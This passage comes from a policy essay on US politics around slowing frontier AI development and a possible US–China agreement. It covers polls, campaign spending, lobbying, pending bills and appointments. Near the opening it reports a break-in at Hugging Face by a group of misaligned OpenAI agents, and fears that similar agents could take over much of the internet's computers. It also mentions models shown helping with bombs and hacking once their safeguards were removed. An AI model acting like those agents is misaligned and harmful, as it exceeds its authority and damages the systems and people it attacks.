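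On 12 September Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the pace of AI development: AI had begun to accelerate its own development that summer, and the Hugging Face break-in showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a similar group could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under his plan, companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally their governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states.

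Elon Musk and Altman publicly agreed with him. Altman also told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). OpenAI lobbied Congress for mandatory safety rules and supported global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities" (IAPP, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed. They played down the danger of runaway AI and thought each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

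Trump responded the next day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes him blaming the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen". On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering".

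### Are competitors credible witnesses?

The most obvious objection is that Amodei's company stands to gain. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Trump's allies have called the executives' warnings overblown or self-serving. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the case more carefully. He thinks Amodei's fear is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Every step of the plan would also benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does.

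Karpf thinks the evaluators would be weak too. Their funder would have to match the industry's enormous salaries, probably with money from the same investors, or lose them to the companies they inspect. Supervisors inside banks have power because the law puts them there. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay by listing evaluators with inside access among five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing the frontier.

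People who trust warnings from AI company staff usually argue that people seldom say things that damage their own business unless they believe them. This argument holds only if the statement really does damage the business. Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies selling shares have to disclose risks and can face lawsuits if they don't. Amodei's call for a joint slowdown also hurts his business less than it seems to. He wrote that coordinated pacing wouldn't mean "sacrificing commercial advantage", and a company that is ahead when everyone slows down keeps its lead.

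Anthropic's unilateral actions are better evidence. With his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. That is a real sacrifice in a market this competitive. But the AI Futures Project, in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

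Many scientists aren't convinced by Anthropic either. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's "Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO" (November 2026) names the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. They accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also object that in February Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own. The signers agree about Anthropic's conduct but not necessarily about the danger of AI, since some of them want it to develop faster. The statement arguably strengthens the case for an agreement, because it suggests that even a company founded on caution will race if nothing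 stops its rivals. But it also gives officials another reason to ignore Amodei.

Coxon is a more credible witness on this point because he left a very valuable job, though his resignation shows only that he was sincere. Facts that outsiders can check matter more. Hugging Face detected the break-in, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. An official who distrusts every AI company can still believe Hugging Face's account, because it was the victim.

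### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent superintelligence, sends staff to legislators' offices to explain the risk of extinction and ask each legislator to take a public position. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, gives the fullest account. Both authors declare a conflict of interest because they belong to a community that some ControlAI staff helped to found.

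In December 2024, about three people in Britain with no contacts in politics began writing to parliamentarians. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed the group's statement, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The signers accept that experts see a risk of extinction, that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and that Britain should regulate the most powerful systems, but they don't call for a treaty.

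Among politicians who hadn't supported the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed. This figure sensibly excludes those who signed without a meeting, but it also excludes everyone who ignored the invitation. If one politician in five had agreed to a meeting, for example, the campaign would have won over only about a tenth of those it approached. Those who agreed to meet were probably more open to the idea than their colleagues.

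ControlAI gained signatures faster than some other British campaigns. It added nearly eight a month, against about seven for the People's Pledge, which sought a referendum on membership of the European Union, and fewer than four for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask gained almost ten a month, but it had about ten times as many staff as ControlAI, and its supporters only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008. By May, ControlAI's campaign had led to two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment, sponsored by 11 MPs, that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

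The American numbers are much smaller. Over about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices. At two members a month, meeting all 535 would take 22 years, so the method needs many more people before it could build a majority. ControlAI now reports more than 100 briefings for members and staff, and over 195,000 messages from constituents, but doesn't say how many members changed their position. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) gives a worldwide total of 279 lawmakers by March 2026, which also counts everyone it reached, whether or not they were persuaded.

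Lawmakers hear from the industry far more often. British records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 list at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and companies or other groups that favour the technology, and about one with ControlAI. In Washington, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of the House Homeland Security Committee on their new models capable of hacking in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

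### What might change an official's mind

That same month, the committee and a research centre of the Department of Homeland Security invited every House member to try AI models without their safeguards. According to a *Politico* article republished by the House Homeland Security Committee, members saw how easily the models could help someone build a bomb, plan a terrorist attack or break into computers. Members at a demonstration like this don't have to rely on a company's account. But they learn from it to fear criminals, and the natural response is better safeguards at home, which don't require China's help.

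Testimony about loss of control can also make an impression on legislators. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, discussed superintelligence at a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes Dusty Johnson, a Republican, as suspecting that the session had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Jill Tokuda, a Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems. An accident in a rival's laboratory would be a national security threat that an American lead wouldn't prevent. Concern about such an accident could lead someone who sees a race towards supporting an agreement, although Tokuda's question didn't commit her to one.

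Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, and worried about the kinds of things it describes. But when Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

These are anecdotes, and neither they nor ControlAI's counts compare officials who received a warning with similar officials who didn't. Experiments on other subjects have made similar comparisons. In "How Research Affects Policy" (2021), Jonas Hjort and colleagues told randomly chosen Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters increase tax payments. Those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters. In "Call Your Legislator" (2015), Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole found that calls from constituents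 made Michigan legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support an anti-bullying bill.

Both results suggest that briefings and constituents' messages can change what officials do. The effect would probably be smaller for an AI agreement, which would be expensive, has disputed benefits and might face opposition from some of the world's richest companies. Reminder letters are cheap and proven to work, and few people lobby in favour of bullying. Campaigners could measure the effect fairly easily by briefing congressional offices in random order and comparing what briefed and not-yet-briefed members say and sponsor over the following months.

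### Did the warnings move Washington?

In 2026 US officials acted mostly after new capabilities and incidents.

| Date | Event | What officials said or did |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic reveals what Mythos can do | Bessent becomes alarmed, and in early May the Commerce Department signs new testing agreements with three companies |
| May–June | The White House drafts an order on reviewing new models | Trump cancels the signing on 21 May, then signs a weaker version on 2 June |
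| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Two House members propose a bill within days |
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter | Altman says he has discussed pacing with White House officials |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Trump rejects it, while House Speaker Mike Johnson calls for "one big meeting" with the industry |
| 29 September | Company heads meet Trump | Six companies sign a voluntary accord |

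Bessent is the clearest example of a senior official who became more worried. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May he was privately alarmed at how slowly AI policy was moving, and thought the White House's top cyber official had responded too slowly to Mythos. This was two months before the employees' letter and four before Amodei's essay. Mythos's ability to find hidden flaws seems to have been the main cause. Officials learned of it from Anthropic's announcement, but they could see why it was dangerous without relying on the company's opinion about extinction. In September Bessent proposed the incident channel with China but still spoke of a race that America had to win, so his alarm had not made him give up the race view.

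The bill that followed the Hugging Face break-in is weaker evidence than it seems that such incidents persuade legislators, because Rep. Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind it, was already convinced of the danger. According to lgonza, he was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk before ControlAI's campaign began. The incident gave him an opportunity to act, and may have helped him find a Republican partner, Nathaniel Moran. The bill would have the Commerce Department accredit outside auditors and create a post to oversee AI security, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, republished by Lieu's office.

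The September accord is the best evidence that a warning had an effect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it 17 days after Amodei's essay, and it includes outside evaluators, the first step he had proposed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord fills one page, is "morally binding" in Trump's words, and refers only vaguely to future laws. Amodei called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the problem as solved. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

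But other pressures led in the same direction. Companies had been reporting one incident after another, AI was an issue in the coming elections, and the industry preferred a voluntary pact to a law. It had already weakened the June order, which cut the government's review of new models from 90 days to 30 (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). In May, when Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested safety reviews like those for new drugs, other officials had to walk the idea back (Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). Amodei's essay probably influenced what the companies signed more than whether Trump called them together.

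Trump cited the US lead over China both before and after the warnings. When he cancelled the May signing, Newsday quotes him as saying "We're leading China" and that he didn't want anything to get in the way. On 26 September, two months after the employees' letter and two weeks after Amodei's essay, he compared the fears to "hoaxes" such as global warming. He also ruled out combining efforts with Beijing because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that three days later he said governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies.

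It may have made things worse that the warning came from Amodei. Basu calls him a "MAGA bogeyman", meaning that Trump's supporters treat him as an enemy, and a president is unlikely to concede a point to someone his own voters dislike. Speaker Johnson, a Republican whom Trump listens to, accepted that AI needs "some guardrails" so that it "doesn't run away", but he too insisted on keeping the lead over China. Even someone Trump trusts would have to explain how the United States could slow down without losing that lead. The tools requested in the July letter could be part of the answer, because they would let Washington check that China had slowed down too, but the most useful ones are still years away.

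## US voters, campaign money and appointments

Trump heard the warnings of 2026 and kept citing the American lead over China. But he can't run again in 2028, and his party has just lost Congress. Americans who want an agreement can try to make restraint safer for politicians to support, or they can help choose the next decision-makers. The public largely shares their worries about AI, but is much more divided when the question involves China.

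### What the polls find

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and only 8% too slowly. Even among Republicans, 54% said too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while a little under half said the same of competing with China. The Pew Research Center had similarly found in June that 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important that the United States lead the world in AI.

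In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. The institute campaigns for such a policy, but Roussel and colleagues note that a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported its findings. In September 2026, however, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They would probably accept a verified slowdown more readily than a halt.

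A Politico poll published in mid-September 2026 found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that respondents were divided on whether it was acceptable for the US to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead.

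Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, from April 2026, reports more support for caution. When forced to choose, most voters preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. The wording may explain part of the difference, since "stricter rules" sounds milder than slowing down and falling behind. Other polls also conflict. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial* supports the race view, while Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll for a coalition of artists that supports the opposite view.

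These trade-offs ask people to accept that America may fall behind, whereas under an agreement China would slow down too. Fox News came closer to describing an agreement on 15–18 May 2026, when it asked voters whether the United States should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. The result was 51% to 49%. Six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate, six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone, and independents split evenly. But the question didn't name China, probably the country Americans would least like to coordinate with, or mention inspections, which might have reassured some of them.

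### Does mentioning China change minds?

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, concluded in July 2024 that the threat of China leading in AI can soften support for restrictions at home. A plurality of its respondents thought a Chinese lead was a greater danger to Americans than rapid AI development in the United States, but only a minority wanted rapid development.

A poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for safeguards, tested how far support for federal oversight depends on the question. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that support among 1,007 likely voters ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) sets out the opposing case, including the claim that premature rules would cede ground to China. None of the versions covered whether to let Chinese officials into American data centres.

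Comparing these polls can't isolate the effect of mentioning China, because the questions differ in other ways too. An experiment could do so by asking two randomly chosen groups the same question and mentioning China to only one of them. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4.4 percentage points. A third group could be told that China had agreed to the same limits and to inspections. If support recovered in that group, it would show that voters object to falling behind rather than to dealing with China.

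Many voters also don't know who is ahead. When the Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June, 36% said that China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, and a third weren't sure. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put China first, by 43% to 30%. The United States is ahead, so a freeze would favour it, but a voter who thinks China is ahead could see it as a surrender. A president who wanted a deal would have to convince these voters that America was ahead, which Trump also says when he refuses to slow down.

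### Why a majority may not decide an election

A candidate gains little from a popular position if voters don't associate it with a party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 24% thought she would have done about the same, more than gave that answer for any other policy area.

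Polls also measure how many people hold a view, not how much they care. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still vote on prices, immigration or party loyalty, while a company that expects a law to cost it billions will focus almost entirely on that law. Congress has been slow to respond despite these majorities. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

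### The money and the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, tried to shape AI policy through the 2026 elections. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts total spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

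Their biggest fight was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, so nearly three of every ten dollars went to this contest. Bores came second to Micah Lasher.

Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so his win over Bores was not a clear defeat for that cause. Leading the Future removed one critic of the industry, but the winner also wanted safeguards. Public First lost despite outspending its opponents almost two to one. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. After his defeat, he and two other state legislators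 called for an independently verified pact among AI companies to pace their work, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*.

Neither network spent much on close races in November. The Intercept found in late October that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

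Larger figures for the industry's losses mostly reflect cryptocurrency money. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto or AI money lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. But White (2026) later reported in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that about $170 million of the $250 million in campaign money came from crypto, including most of the money in the costliest race, for a Senate seat in Ohio. She also explains that super PACs can claim impressive success rates because they back many candidates who were going to win anyway. Backing them rewards loyalty and makes other legislators afraid to cross the super PACs.

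AI probably did matter to some voters, mainly because of data centres. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger over them helped Democrats win. A vote against a data centre may only reflect worry about electricity bills, and there is much less sign that voters were thinking about superintelligence or China.

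Most Republicans backed by either AI network in close races lost, including those funded by the side that wanted more safeguards. Their losses seem to reflect a bad year for Republicans more than voters' views on AI policy. The clearest effect of the midterms may be on other politicians, who have now seen that a candidate can survive the industry's opposition. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but the industry may try again. Leading the Future has just over $20 million left, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, expect spending in 2028 to far exceed that of the midterms.

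### What the new Congress can do

From January, Democrats will control the committees that call hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills move. They can also put money for inspection technology into spending bills. They can't make Trump negotiate, and he can veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A treaty would need 67 senators, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

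Three serious frontier-AI bills have already been proposed. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act, from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act, from Democratic representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

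The main provisions of the SAFE AI Act that Hashim and colleagues describe are all domestic, and none creates a mechanism for an agreement with China. But the Act would give the US government much of what it needs to keep its side of one. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much compute and other resources go into building them. It could also require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. American negotiators could then offer China a limit that the US government had the legal power to enforce.

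The delay before most of the bill takes effect is a serious weakness. Emergency powers to halt development would apply almost immediately, but most measures would not start for 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

The Great American AI Act, an earlier House draft from June 2026, has a title on research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). But it would limit China's part in standards coalitions led by the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Such coalitions could help allies agree on tests, but a US–China agreement would need China to accept the same tests, or at least to recognise the results.

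Safety campaigners haven't pushed Congress hard for a deal either. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate to demand, at a minimum, binding government standards, independent evaluations and no weakening of state laws. These minimum demands did not include an agreement with China. This is sensible lobbying, because domestic rules need fewer votes and no foreign partner, and it fits Kokotajlo's advice to regulate American companies first. But a senator could meet every one of these demands and still think the United States must win the race.

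### New people and old policies

Changing appointments is quicker than changing a president. The record since January 2025 shows how loosely people and policies are connected.

Trump began his second term with David Sacks, a technology investor, as his adviser on AI and Michael Kratsios as his science adviser. Mike Waltz, a long-standing critic of Beijing, became national security adviser. In May 2025 Trump replaced Waltz with Marco Rubio, who also remained secretary of state. Rubio was hardly softer on China, which had imposed sanctions on him when he was a senator. The loss of many staff that month also weakened the National Security Council, which had led the AI talks under Biden.

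The Treasury's role grew out of the tariff war. In May 2025 Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Geneva to negotiate a truce. Further rounds followed, and the same negotiators took on other disputes, including the ownership of TikTok's American business. When plans for separate AI talks stalled in 2026, these trade talks were still working. Bessent was also one of the officials alarmed by Mythos. His department got the role largely because it already had regular meetings, Chinese counterparts and the president's confidence.

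| When | Change of person | What happened to policy |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump replaces Biden | Trump revokes Biden's order on AI safety. Chip controls remain, and official AI talks don't resume until 2026. |
| May 2025 | Rubio takes over Waltz's duties | Two months later, Washington reverses its halt on sales of the H20 chip to China. |
| 2026 | The Treasury takes the lead on AI talks with China | Washington proposes incident alerts but won't discuss chip controls. |
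| June–December 2026 | Trump remains president and Bessent remains at the Treasury | Washington moves from a weak review order to a deadline for outside safety audits. |

The change of president clearly mattered in the first row. The second row looks more like a coincidence, because replacing one critic of China with another doesn't explain the decision to sell China more chips. That decision depended on what Trump wanted from trade and on who could reach him, including Jensen Huang.

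The last row is the most encouraging for people who can't change who holds office. Since Trump cancelled the signing in May, incidents and pressure have changed what his administration requires of companies, although he still rejects joint limits with China. The White House's SI Force, which handles advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also write that the MONITOR Act would in effect turn the administration's current approach into law.

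Appointments can still affect the details. An official who knows the technology can decide what counts as an incident or draft a proposal that the president later needs. The talks are also fragile because they depend on Bessent. If he left, his successor might care only about tariffs, and no law requires the Treasury to keep discussing AI.

### Suspicion in both parties

Changing which party holds power wouldn't remove distrust of China. In May 2026 American Compass, a conservative think tank, asked 1,000 Americans about Chinese companies. Seventy per cent, including 76% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats, agreed that the Communist Party controls both the companies and the military, so helping one can help the other. An agreement that gave Chinese companies American chips or research methods would face this objection in both parties.

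The scandal over Nvidia has made such concessions harder. Huang resigned on 12 November over an affair with a woman whom US officials had identified as a Chinese spy. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later after pressure from Trump. At hearings in early December, Huang said he hadn't known she might be a Chinese asset or that chips were reaching China through her company. Members of both parties attacked him. Democrats plan more hearings when they take control, so the first effect of their victory on China policy may be pressure for stricter chip controls.

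Democrats who might run for president are talking more about AI safety but rarely about a deal. *2028 Democrats like Newsom and Pritzker lean in on AI safety* (Curi, 2026) describes an executive order by California Governor Gavin Newsom as part of this shift. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that the party is turning anxiety about AI into a campaign theme. Yet none of the possible candidates Axios asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed pause answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). They may feel more pressure now. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes clear dividing lines among the front-runners, and a Transformer poll published with that article found that voters want the next president to support a slowdown.

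A Republican successor might not differ much from Trump. Vance, for example, wasn't sure that the United States could pause if China didn't. Electing a Democrat wouldn't guarantee restraint either, since Biden introduced the first sweeping chip controls. But he also began the AI talks with China, so the same president can compete and negotiate.

The next president could also leave an agreement, as Trump left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, three years after Barack Obama's government negotiated it. Senate approval makes leaving politically harder but doesn't prevent it. The Senate approved Reagan's missile treaty by 93 votes to 5, and Trump withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations.

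Plan A's deal would run from 2029 to 2040 and would have to survive the elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had a one-in-four chance of producing a president who left the deal, the deal would have a 56% chance of surviving both. That risk would give Beijing good reason to ask for benefits early. Putting the American limits into law would make it harder for a president to leave, because a president can end an executive agreement alone but needs Congress to repeal a statute.

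Chinese citizens, by contrast, can't vote Xi out, fund an opponent or campaign for a different negotiating team. The Communist Party will choose its next leadership at a congress due in 2027, and Xi faces no term limit as general secretary. American campaigners could elect a president who wants an agreement and still find that Xi doesn't. Scientists who advise the Chinese government have more access than any foreign campaigner, but they can't replace its leaders either.

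### Can a hawk make the deal?

One reader of Astral Codex Ten objected to Plan A on the grounds that only Nixon could have opened relations with China, and that an AI deal would similarly need a right-wing president with firm support from his own side. The reasoning is that voters can't easily judge a complicated agreement, so they judge the person who signs it. They expect a dove to sign almost anything, but infer that a deal must be good if a hawk signs it.

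Suppose voters initially think a deal with China has a 30% chance of being good for America. They believe a dove would sign every good deal and 80% of bad ones, while a hawk would sign 60% of good deals and only 5% of bad ones. If the dove signs, they should raise their estimate to about 35%. If the hawk signs, they should raise it to about 84%. But the hawk is less likely to sign even a good deal, so waiting for a hawk may help an agreement win support at home while making it less likely that one is signed at all.

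Some experimental evidence supports the idea. "Hawks, Doves, and Peace" (2019), by the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks, tested it in surveys of Americans and found that hawks have an advantage over doves in seeking reconciliation with an enemy, whether the effort succeeds or fails. But survey respondents don't hear months of attacks from the AI industry or a rival candidate, and letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres is harder for the public to accept than reconciliation in general.

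Doves can make deals too, but they may have to make bigger concessions at home. In 2010 Obama won the Senate's approval for New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, by 71 votes to 26. To help get Republican votes, his administration promised more than $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex.

Trump has some of Nixon's advantages. His own voters are the most attached to the lead over China, and many of them would listen to him on this but not to a Democrat. Democrats would find it awkward to oppose a slowdown that most of their voters want. He also doesn't have to face another election. But his credibility with his own voters depends on looking tough on China. Beeton cites reports that the administration tried to send hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to suppliers of the Chinese military and asked for a share of the revenue. If voters believe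 these reports, they may see an AI agreement as another favour to Beijing rather than as proof that the terms are good.

Trump also has to want the deal, and so far he doesn't. If he leaves office in January 2029 without one, a Democratic successor with 50 Democratic senators would need 17 Republicans to approve a treaty. Those Republicans might well demand stricter chip controls or more money for military AI in return, and either would make Beijing less willing to sign.
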